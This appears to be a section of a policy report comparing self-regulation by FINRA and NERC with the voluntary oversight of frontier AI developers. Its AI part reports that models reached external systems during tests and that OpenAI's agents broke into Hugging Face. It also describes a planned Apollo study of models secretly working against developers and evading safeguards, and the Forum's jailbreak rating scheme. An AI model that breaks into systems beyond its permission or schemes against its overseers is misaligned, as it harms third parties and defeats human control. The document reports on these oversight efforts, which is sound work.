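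A stricter standard, EOP-012-1, required owners to make repairs if their plants could not run at specified low temperatures. NERC submitted it in October 2022 and FERC approved it in February 2023, but its terms were generous to owners. They could exempt themselves for technical, commercial or operational reasons, and nobody was assigned to check. They had five years to add freeze protection to existing plants, and some repair plans had no deadline. FERC ordered NERC to tighten these terms within a year.

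Some companies argued that they should not have to comply until they had a way to recover the cost. FERC replied that they could seek the money elsewhere, but that its task under the 2005 law was to judge whether a standard improved reliability.

When FERC approved the second version in June 2024, the first was "approved, but not yet effective", according to the notice in the Federal Register. FERC found the second version's exemptions ambiguous and gave NERC nine months to fix them. In January 2025 NERC's board used its special powers to meet the deadline. FERC approved the third version, EOP-012-3, on 18 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 October, more than 14 years after the 2011 cold spell.

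EOP-012-3 gives owners 24 months to fix faults in existing freeze protection and 48 months to install new protection, so some plants could lawfully remain unprotected until late in the decade. Owners can no longer excuse themselves by citing "reasonable cost" or "good business practices". An enforcement body, usually a regional one, must confirm every exemption, and owners must review their exemptions at least every three years.

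An owner can still seek an exemption if the expense would make it close a plant early or abandon one it is building. The Union of Concerned Scientists wanted FERC to remove this exemption because enforcement staff would have to judge a company's finances and future plans. A group representing grid operators also called the test subjective. One argument for the exemption is that a closed plant supplies no power in any weather, and the 2005 law does not let FERC or NERC order a replacement. FERC approved the standard with the exemption and told NERC to report on claimed exemptions every two years for a limited period.

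## FINRA and the securities industry

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees about 3,200 American firms that trade shares, bonds and other investments. Like NERC, it works under supervised self-regulation, in its case supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). But the harm it deals with is different, because a broker who deceives a customer gains what the customer loses. Brokers share a reputation, so a scandal at one firm can scare investors away from the rest, but some ways of overcharging customers benefit every firm.

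### From the Maloney Act to FINRA

American stock exchanges disciplined their own members long before any federal agency did. But in the 1930s many securities traded "over the counter", directly between dealers, many of whom belonged to no exchange. The SEC, which Congress created in 1934, could not easily watch thousands of small firms. The Maloney Act of 1938 let dealers form private associations that would register with the SEC, write rules and punish members who broke them. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939.

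The Act gave dealers a reason to join the new club. Dealers who brought new securities to market usually sold them to other dealers at a discount, and the NASD could forbid its members to give that discount to nonmembers. A dealer could still stay out until 1983, when Congress required nearly every broker who deals with the public to join.

In 1971 the NASD opened Nasdaq, a computer network that displayed dealers' prices for shares. The association now owned a market and also policed the dealers who traded on it. It sold its stake in Nasdaq between 2000 and 2006. In 2007 it merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that oversaw the exchange's member firms, and the combined body was named FINRA. Until then, large firms had answered to both regulators. NASD members had to approve the change, and the association promised each of them $35,000 from the expected savings if they did.

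### How FINRA works now

FINRA counted 3,184 member firms in 2025, 2,832 of them small. It also counted 639,723 registered representatives, the people licensed to deal with customers. The law makes membership compulsory, so a firm that FINRA expels has to give up its securities business.

FINRA and its subsidiaries spent $1.72bn in 2025, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). About 60% of their operating revenue came from regulatory fees, which depend mainly on firms' trading, income, staff and branches. Another 23% came from charges for services such as licensing exams, and 17% from contract work, such as overseeing trading for stock exchanges. FINRA also has a $2.3bn reserve, which it built largely from the sale of Nasdaq. It took in more than it needed in 2025 and gave members $150m in rebates.

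The rebates were about twice as large as the fines. FINRA imposed $74.2m in fines in 2025, according to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, and ordered wrongdoers to give up another $3.4m in profits. A single $26m fine on Robinhood Securities made up about a third of the total, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*. FINRA budgets for its operations as if it will collect no fines and does not base staff pay on them, so its investigators have no direct financial reason to punish more. It spends the money on computer systems, staff training and help for firms that want to follow the rules, among other things, so members as a group get part of their fines back as services.

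FINRA's own employees examine the firms, whereas INPO borrows many of its inspectors from other members. In 2025, FINRA's staff carried out 970 routine examinations, about one for every three firms, choosing the firms according to risk. They also worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations prompted by a particular cause, and computers searched each day's trading for signs of manipulation.

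If FINRA's staff find a violation and the firm will not settle, a hearing panel decides the case. The firm can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which has members from inside and outside the industry, then to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court. In 2025 FINRA barred 187 people from the industry, suspended 235 and expelled one firm. It also ordered $17.1m to be repaid to customers. Anyone can look up a broker's disciplinary record in BrokerCheck, a free online database, so customers can find out far more about their broker than people living near a nuclear plant can find out about the plant.

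Appeals can be very slow. FINRA took four years to investigate and penalize Frank Black, who ran a small firm in North Carolina. The SEC took four more to decide his appeal, and both bodies then spent another two reconsidering part of the case. His sanctions came to a little over $70,000. The New Civil Liberties Alliance (NCLA 2026), a legal group that wants the courts to curb FINRA, gives this account in support of his appeal.

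FINRA must submit new rules and fees to the SEC, which publishes them for comment. The SEC can reject a proposed rule and can add to, delete or rewrite an existing one. The government can also take over a task. In November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a record of US share and option trading that FINRA and the exchanges jointly run. It cited cost overruns and problems with funding and governance.

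FINRA's board has 12 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive. FINRA explained in January 2026 that the board itself appoints the public governors, from candidates its nominating committee puts forward. Public governors can have worked in finance. The 12 serving in June 2026 included a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler, a former technology chief of Morgan Stanley and two former heads of the SEC division that oversees trading. One of the industry governors was Robinhood's chief legal officer, who joined the board the year after the $26m fine. FINRA's staff, rather than its governors, decide enforcement cases.

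### The missing odd eighths

In the early 1990s, American shares traded in eighths of a dollar. Nasdaq dealers bought shares at one posted price, sold them at a slightly higher one, and earned the difference, called the spread. A dealer who bought at $20 and sold at $20⅛ made 12.5 cents a share. Many dealers competed to trade popular shares, so investors could expect narrow spreads on them.

In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) examined quotes for 100 actively traded Nasdaq shares. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth, such as ⅛ or ⅜. Quoting in quarters instead kept the spread between the best buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. At that spread, an investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again at unchanged quotes lost at least $250 to the dealers, compared with $125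 at a spread of one eighth.

The pattern looked like collusion because each dealer seemed to have a reason to break it. If everyone else was selling at $20¼, a dealer who offered $20⅛ would have had the best price in the market and could expect more customers. It was strange that none of the many dealers in each share tried this. Christie and Schultz checked whether the use of fewer prices to simplify bargaining, the amount of trading, or other known influences on spreads could explain the pattern, and found that none could. They had no recording of dealers agreeing on anything, so they claimed only that they could not rule out an unspoken agreement.

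On 26 and 27 May 1994, newspapers reported findings that Nasdaq dealers avoided odd-eighth quotes. On the 27th, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft suddenly began to use odd eighths, and average spreads in those shares fell by nearly half. Apple followed on the next trading day. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) described the change in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* It is stronger evidence of collusion than the original pattern, because news coverage can frighten dealers who have been keeping prices up but does not change the cost of dealing in the shares.

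An unspoken agreement needs some way to punish a dealer who breaks it. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) suggest that Nasdaq's screens made this possible by showing which dealer had posted each quote, so the others could harass a dealer who narrowed the spread or refuse to trade with him. Simaan and colleagues predicted that dealers would use odd fractions more often on newer electronic trading networks, where they could post quotes anonymously, and their data were consistent with this.

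Some economists thought the pattern had an innocent explanation. Brokers often sent their customers' orders to a favoured dealer as long as he matched the best price on the screen, so a dealer who offered a better price might win few extra orders. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* attributes the pattern to this practice and finds that ordinary economic differences between shares can account for it. The practice could explain why dealers had little to gain from undercutting, but it does not easily explain why spreads halved in a day. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, studied shares that moved from Nasdaq to an exchange and found that their spreads narrowed. He disclosed that he was a consultant to investors suing the dealers.

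Those lawsuits ended in settlements of about $1bn, and in July 1996 the Justice Department settled an antitrust case against 24 dealers. The following month the SEC found that the NASD had failed to oversee Nasdaq adequately or to investigate and enforce some of its rules, and that dealers had exercised undue influence over its regulatory work (Bureaucracy Times, *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules*, 2026).

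The six firms in the invented industry cooperated because an accident at one hurt the rest. On Nasdaq, wide spreads hurt investors but benefited all the dealers, so the members had a reason to tolerate them. Better inspections could not have changed that incentive while dealers had so much influence over what the inspectors looked for.

The NASD accepted 14 undertakings in 1996. It had to give independent public and non-industry representatives a substantial place in its governance and keep an internal audit office that answered to a committee whose majority came from outside the industry. It also agreed to spend another $100m on policing over five years. It had already begun to separate its regulators from the people who ran Nasdaq.

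From 1997 the SEC also required dealers to display a customer's order if its price was better than their own. An investor could now offer to buy at an odd eighth and have other investors see the offer. The rule made wide spreads harder to maintain even if dealers still wanted them, and it did not depend on the NASD becoming a stricter regulator.

### Why a brokers' club investigates too little

An SRO can be lax even if its member brokers don't collude. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models an SRO that decides how often to investigate its members for fraud and how heavily to punish them. The members then compete for customers, who know how strict the SRO is. Despite this competition, an SRO that serves its members investigates less often in the model than customers would like.

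A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a customer's investment gains $10,000 half the time and nothing the other half, and only the broker can see which has happened. A dishonest broker can report no gain and keep the money. The SRO investigates a share p of such reports. If it finds a lie, it returns the $10,000 to the customer and fines the broker $5,000. The broker receives a fee, w, only when he reports a gain. Honesty pays him at least as well as theft if

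w ≥ 10,000(1 − p) − 5,000p

or, more simply, if w is at least 10,000 − 15,000p. When investigations are rare, customers have to pay a large fee to make honesty worthwhile. Competition cannot bring the fee down, because customers know that a broker who charged less would do better by stealing from them.

Suppose also that each investigation costs $600, which customers end up paying, that brokers need an average of $500 per customer to stay in business, and that customers could earn $1,800 by putting their money elsewhere.

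| Who decides how often to investigate | Share of reports investigated | Broker's average pay | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 60% | $500 | $4,320 |
| The brokers' SRO, with no government threat | 25% | $3,125 | $1,800 |
| The brokers' SRO, with a government ready to act | 55% | $875 | $3,960 |

Customers would choose 60%, because more investigations would cost money without lowering the fee any further. The SRO would choose 25%, because customers would take their money elsewhere if it chose any less. No broker steals in either case, so counting frauds would not show that the SRO is lax. Customers lose because they pay a higher fee than necessary to keep brokers honest.

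Suppose the government can also run investigations, but less efficiently. A programme would cost $300 per customer to set up and $3,000 per investigation, five times what the SRO pays for each one. The government would find it worthwhile to raise the rate to 60% if the SRO investigated fewer than 55% of reports, so the SRO investigates 55%. Its members earn less than they would with no government, but more than if the government stepped in. In the general model, too, the SRO does just enough to keep the government from stepping in.

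In this example, the government never investigates anyone, yet each customer gains $2,160 because it is ready to do so. A lack of government investigations may therefore be a sign that the threat works. But the SRO responds to how serious the threat is. If setting up a programme would cost the government $1,500 per customer, the SRO could relax to 35%.

An experimental test, *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, supports the model's predictions, including that inefficient government oversight can remove most of the members' extra profit. But the experiment can't show how closely a real SRO resembles the one in the model, which is assumed to serve only its members. A regulator with public governors and a professional staff may be stricter.

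Customers can also punish a broker by leaving when results are poor, though this sometimes punishes an honest broker who had a bad year. In later work, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007) find in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* that the threat of investigation by an SRO can weaken this discipline, leaving brokers better off and customers worse off. The SRO's existence may thus make customers less watchful than they should be.

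### A proposed industry majority

On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones. The board would have between 13 and 20 members, including the chief executive, and the industry would have one or two more seats than the public. Industry members could also hold a majority on the committees for nominations, finance and regulatory policy, but not on the audit committee. Governors could serve for nine years in a row instead of six. FINRA is separately asking the SEC to release it from the 1996 undertaking on the make-up of its board.

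FINRA's main argument is that the NASD no longer exists in the form that caused the trouble. FINRA does not own Nasdaq, so its governors cannot protect dealers' profits in a market it runs. According to Bureaucracy Times, FINRA also argues that governors from the industry bring expertise, and that the SEC, the audit staff and an independent hearing process would still guard against favouritism.

The sale of Nasdaq removed one serious conflict of interest, but the conflict in DeMarzo and colleagues' model would remain because it arises in any SRO that serves its members, whether or not the SRO owns a market. An industry majority would not control individual cases, but it could influence the budget, the rules and the choice of future public governors. The change would make FINRA depend more on the SEC to keep it strict.

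FINRA filed 127 fewer formal disciplinary actions in 2025 than in 2024, a drop of about 23%, according to a law firm's analysis reported in InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire*. In June 2026 FINRA published a review of its enforcement programme by two outside experts, who made 24 recommendations. They want FINRA to consult firms before demanding information, let firms challenge the demands before a neutral decision-maker, and stop investigating some violations more than five years old. The changes would address many of the firms' long-standing complaints, according to National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program*. FINRA's chief executive has promised to draw on the recommendations.

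The SEC was revising its own enforcement procedures at about the same time. In the model, an SRO relaxes when the government does. These events fit that pattern, but they have other possible explanations. Brian Rubin, a defence lawyer, told InvestmentNews that a rising stock market produces fewer cases, that there are fewer firms to discipline, and that FINRA now settles more problems informally. Some of the recommendations would also make investigations fairer without weakening them. For example, a firm can answer investigators sooner if it knows what they suspect.

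### Advisers who reoffend

FINRA's public records let economists measure misconduct by individual advisers. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) followed every registered adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. They found that 7% had a record of misconduct, and that the share was over 15% at some of the largest firms. About a third of those with a record had offended more than once.

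Most of the cases were serious. Common allegations included misrepresenting an investment, trading without the customer's permission and fraud. The median settlement paid to customers was $40,000 and the average was $550,000, according to NBER's *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct*. Egan and colleagues also found that advisers with a record of misconduct were five times as likely to offend as similar colleagues at the same firm and in the same place who had no record.

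About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year, International Adviser reported from the 2016 draft. They tended to move to less reputable firms. Customers cannot tell from a FINRA licence which kind of firm they are dealing with. Those who check an adviser's record can avoid the less reputable firms, but those who don't may keep them in business. The result resembles adverse selection, though it happens inside a club that everyone must join.

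The study provides less evidence about how well FINRA regulates. It does not compare advisers under FINRA with similar advisers under a government agency, and a settlement does not prove misconduct, since a firm may pay to avoid the expense of a hearing. The study does show that advisers often stay in the industry after an employer dismisses them. FINRA, by contrast, can bar a person from every firm at once. In 2025 it barred 187 people, about one in 3,400 of those registered.

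FINRA did not dispute that risk is concentrated among a few brokers. Its economists had reported in 2015 that the riskiest fifth of brokers were connected with more than half of cases of investor harm. Since 2021 a firm has had to consult FINRA before giving certain roles to someone with a serious recent record. A rule in force since 2022 lets FINRA make firms with unusually bad histories set money aside, so that customers who win claims have a better chance of collecting. Egan and colleagues' data end in 2015, so they cannot be used to judge whether these rules have worked.

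Even a strict SRO can push the worst people into a neighbouring industry. Honigsberg and colleagues (2022) found that advisers with bad records can leave FINRA's jurisdiction and go on offering similar services as insurance agents, under lighter state regulation, and that those who do so are disproportionately likely to harm investors again. More than one in ten of the state legislators who oversee insurance regulation work or have worked in the insurance business.

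### Erased complaints

A broker who thinks a complaint on his public record is false can ask to have it erased, a process called expungement. The request goes to arbitrators, private judges who also settle disputes between brokers and customers, and a court must normally confirm their decision. There are good reasons to allow expungement, since a customer may accuse the wrong person or invent a loss, and an unjust complaint can damage a broker's career for years.

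In *Deleting Misconduct*, Honigsberg and Jacob (2021) found that brokers made 6,660 requests from 2007 to 2016 to expunge allegations of misconduct from their records. The requests covered about 12% of the allegations that customers and firms had reported. Arbitrators granted 84% of the requests they decided on the merits. Brokers with an earlier expungement were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct, which suggests that arbitrators were not mainly clearing innocent brokers.

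Brokers whose requests failed did even worse, at nearly five times the average rate. The arbitrators could therefore partly tell the two groups apart, but they erased many complaints that would have warned customers. Outcomes also depended heavily on the arbitrator, since some granted every request and others granted none. The comparison with the average broker is limited because a broker who sells risky products to many small customers may attract more complaints even if he is honest, and so may have more reason to seek expungement.

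The hearings were poorly designed for finding the truth. By the time a broker made his request, the customer had often settled and had little reason to return to argue. Future customers had the most at stake, but they did not know about the hearing. Brokers increasingly used the process, and expungements rose from 59 in 2015 to 545 in 2018, according to figures from an association of investors' lawyers reported in Welsch's *Investor Complaints Are Being Erased From Advisor Records*. Those lawyers benefit when complaints stay on the record, but their claim that brokers win about nine times out of ten is close to Honigsberg and Jacob's approval rate.

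FINRA tightened the process in stages. In 2020 it raised the fees for some requests, which brokers had kept low by adding a token one-dollar claim. Since 2023, brokers who file a separate request have had to meet deadlines and win the unanimous approval of three specially trained arbitrators, selected at random by FINRA's system. FINRA also notifies state regulators, who can oppose the request on behalf of future customers. Honigsberg and Jacob's figures describe the old process, so it would take new data to tell whether arbitrators have become better at recognising false complaints.

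### Alpine Securities and the limits of private power

FINRA's power to close a firm has become its main legal difficulty. Under the private non-delegation doctrine, Congress may not give government power to a private body unless a government agency keeps control over that body. The Constitution's Appointments Clause sets out how the government must appoint officials who hold significant federal power, and FINRA does not choose its staff that way. FINRA's opponents argue that if it is private, the SEC supervises it too loosely, and if it is part of the government, its officials hold their posts unlawfully. The non-delegation doctrine would also apply to a private body with legal power over AI developers.

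Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, used this argument when FINRA tried to expel it. FINRA had already ordered Alpine to stop certain practices. Its enforcement staff accused the firm of continuing them and began a fast-track case to expel it immediately. Alpine could have appealed to the SEC, but only after the expulsion took effect.

A federal district court refused to stop the case. It held that the Appointments Clause did not apply because FINRA was private, and that the SEC's power to review every FINRA decision satisfied the non-delegation doctrine, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *Court of Appeals Partially Rules in Favor of Alpine Securities* (2024). The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed on one point on 22 November 2024. It found that Alpine would probably succeed in challenging FINRA's power to "unilaterally expel a member" before SEC review, according to Sidley's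 *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024).

The court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because it takes effect before the SEC reviews it. If the SEC cancels a fine, the firm gets its money back. But Notice & Comment, a law blog, explains that an expelled firm has to close its securities business at once, and winning an appeal a year later will not bring back its customers or staff. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the deadline for requesting review had passed, but it allowed the fast-track hearing to continue. The court did not decide whether FINRA's officials are government officers.

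The ruling was preliminary and concerned one firm, but its reasoning would apply to any immediate expulsion. It also puts investors at risk, because a firm that is stealing from its customers can continue while the SEC reviews its expulsion. The SEC could reduce the problem by reviewing such cases quickly, though it took four years to decide Frank Black's first appeal. NERC's fines are less of a problem, because its statute gives a company time to ask FERC for a review before it has to pay.

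The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, and FINRA dropped the fast-track case. Alpine continued its wider lawsuit, but the district court dismissed it in April 2026. The court ruled that FINRA is private, that its disciplinary hearings are not government action, and that it is subordinate to the SEC in the way the doctrine requires. Alpine has appealed.

Other brokers are challenging FINRA's fines. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that people the SEC accuses of fraud have a right to a jury before it can fine them, and some brokers claim the same right when FINRA fines them and the SEC upholds the fine. Eric Smith made this claim in the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit. His lawyers at NCLA (2026) say that most of the judges thought his right to a jury had probably been violated, but that the court held it could not help him because he had not first raised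 the point with the SEC. Bantz (2026) reports in *6th Circ. Won't Rehear Mark Cuban-Backed FINRA Challenge* that the Sixth Circuit refused in July 2026 to rehear a challenge to FINRA's in-house discipline. By October a broker had asked the Supreme Court to consider the question, arguing that it would have been "futile" to complain to the SEC first (Corso 2026, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*).

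## What frontier AI developers have set up so far

By December 2026 the largest American developers had an association that funds research and exchanges warnings, and a short safety agreement with the White House. Anthropic and OpenAI also had outside evaluators working with company staff. All of these arrangements are voluntary, and no industry body inspects frontier AI developers as INPO inspects nuclear plants, or fines them as FINRA fines brokers.

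### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit association, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum's *Publications* lists no announcement of a new member since then, up to September 2026. The most notable absentee is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) described xAI as the only major frontier developer outside the Forum. That must mean American developers, since no Chinese company belongs either. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is also not a member.

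To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at large scale. According to the Forum's *Membership*, it must also acknowledge publicly that such models pose risks, publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing them, and have a safety review that can delay or stop a release. It must then take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years. These conditions offer some protection against adverse selection, because a company that has published nothing about safety cannot qualify.

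The Forum has no known power to inspect, rate or expel its members. The membership terms require them to have a review process that can stop a release, but do not provide for anyone to check whether the process ever stops one.

Each member of the Frontier Model Forum has one seat on its board. In December 2025 at least four of the six directors worked in policy or external affairs, judging by their titles in the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). INPO's board consists largely of chief executives, who can order changes at a nuclear plant when they hear that it is badly run, whereas a head of policy usually cannot stop the training of a model.

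The Forum's revenue was $2m in its 2024 financial year and $3m in 2025. Its annual report doesn't state how many staff it has, but $3m cannot pay for many. If members supplied all of the 2025 revenue, they paid an average of $500,000 each, about a tenth of what INPO spends per member.

The founders have also funded outside research. In late 2023 they and several philanthropists set up the $12m AI Safety Fund. It gave $4m to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2m to 11 recipients in November 2025. One grantee, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measure how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Companies, regulators and academics can all use the test. Another grantee wrote roughly 1,000 prompts for testing what models know about bacterial weapons but, before publishing them, had to wait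 for a review of whether that would be dangerous.

By September 2026 the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. The reports explain, among other things, how to test a model for dangerous capabilities and how to decide which results call for extra precautions. A brief from May 2025 describes an emerging agreement among companies about when a model's abilities in biology require further assessment or stronger safeguards. The Forum presents all this as best practice but does not require members to follow it. Because anyone can read these documents, including people at xAI, the documents give a company little reason to join the Forum. The Center for Offshore Safety had the same problem with its free audit guides.

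Members do get something of their own from an agreement that they signed in March 2025 to exchange three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model. They include jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards are supposed to prevent.
- Threats are attempts to steal a model or tamper with it, including signs of who is behind them.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting without human control.

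These warnings are a club good. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, so a single warning can help every member. INPO sets its members a deadline for reporting, but the Forum's annual report does not describe one. It also does not give the number of warnings members have exchanged.

The Forum has begun to rate jailbreaks, though not companies. It published a draft scheme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and invited comments until 21 December 2026. The scheme gives a jailbreak between zero and three points for how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The points produce a rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the added capability matters most, because a jailbreak poses little danger if attackers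 can get the same help elsewhere. With a common scale, a "critical" warning would mean the same thing whichever company issued it.

SpaceX and Nvidia belong to another industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia and 36 other founding members launched in July 2026 (Raj, *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*). The alliance builds and shares open-source security tools and was not set up to oversee developers. Microsoft is the alliance's only founding member that also belongs to the Forum.

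### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Trump had decided that the government should call AI "super intelligence". Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had reached external computer systems during tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

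The signatories agreed to set up four layers of control. First, each company needs internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These controls must also keep models from hacking into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

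The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, but *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns. The Accord also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

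On 3 December, officials met the companies to discuss how to carry out the Accord, and the White House announced the first dates (CNA, 2026).

| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

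The order is a little odd, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards to audit against. The board committee may also meet before the auditor has had time to find much. The phrase "minimum internal standards" suggests that each company can write its own. If so, two auditors could approve two companies with quite different practices.

The Accord includes xAI and Nvidia, which are not in the Forum, but Amazon and Microsoft did not sign it. The government also has a small role in testing. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.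 These agreements are also voluntary, and the centre has no permanent basis in law. It is a weak backstop compared with the NRC, which can close a reactor.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit outside evaluators and give them about the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching promise on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Outside testers have usually worked on a finished model shortly before its release. An evaluator embedded in the company can also follow the training and talk to the people doing it, which gives them a better chance of hearing about problems that don't appear in tests.

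The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a large consulting firm. Anthropic pays Accenture for this work, and the two companies already ran a business group together. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture would probably not meet that requirement. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund the work themselves.

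On 15 October Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can make METR remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

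METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has three levels of access, and SecureBio is on the lowest, where an evaluator examines a narrow question and needs approval to publish. Its task is to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August.

Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because bank examiners work for the government and the banks cannot choose or remove them. Experts quoted in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* worry that Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers. Reviewers who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient, even if they are unpaid.

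OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ a good deal, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

- Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether the existing safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend, and monitoring. It will concentrate on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
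- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its own models.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training and help to debug them. It will publish what it finds, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work sounds closer to technical help than to an audit.

The terms are narrower than Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, which chooses the employees Apollo can interview and can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors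 seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The rule about approved employees may be the most damaging. INPO keeps its reports confidential so that plant workers will speak freely. An OpenAI engineer with something awkward to report may keep quiet if the company has to know about the conversation first.

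OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The assessors can publish their findings after OpenAI has removed confidential information. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Korbak is hardly neutral, but he had been OpenAI's technical contact for an earlier outside investigation, so he knows what access outside investigators need. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise, but he thinks well of the four assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

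The investigation Korbak worked on also shows how short of time evaluators can be. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated and had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. INPO usually sends a far larger team for a full review of one plant.

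### How the arrangements compare with a club

The three arrangements divide up the work of an SRO, and some of it falls to none of them.

| | Frontier Model Forum | White House Accord | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Six companies | Six companies, four of them also in the Forum | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Who pays | Members, jointly | Each company, for its own auditor | Anthropic pays Accenture; nonprofits may pay their own costs |
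| Who inspects | Nobody, as far as is known | An auditor that each company hires | Evaluators that each company selects |
| Who sees the results | Members see warnings; anyone can read the reports | The company's board committee | The company, then the public after redactions |
| Penalty for falling short | None known | None | Bad publicity |

Only the Forum works like a club, because its members pool money and information and can keep some of the benefits to themselves, but it doesn't inspect them. The Accord does provide inspectors, but its companies share nothing except meetings about standards. A bargain like the one among the six invented firms depends on each firm knowing what the others have done. Under the Accord, each company's auditor reports to that company's own board, so Google can't know whether Meta's controls work unless Meta chooses to tell it.

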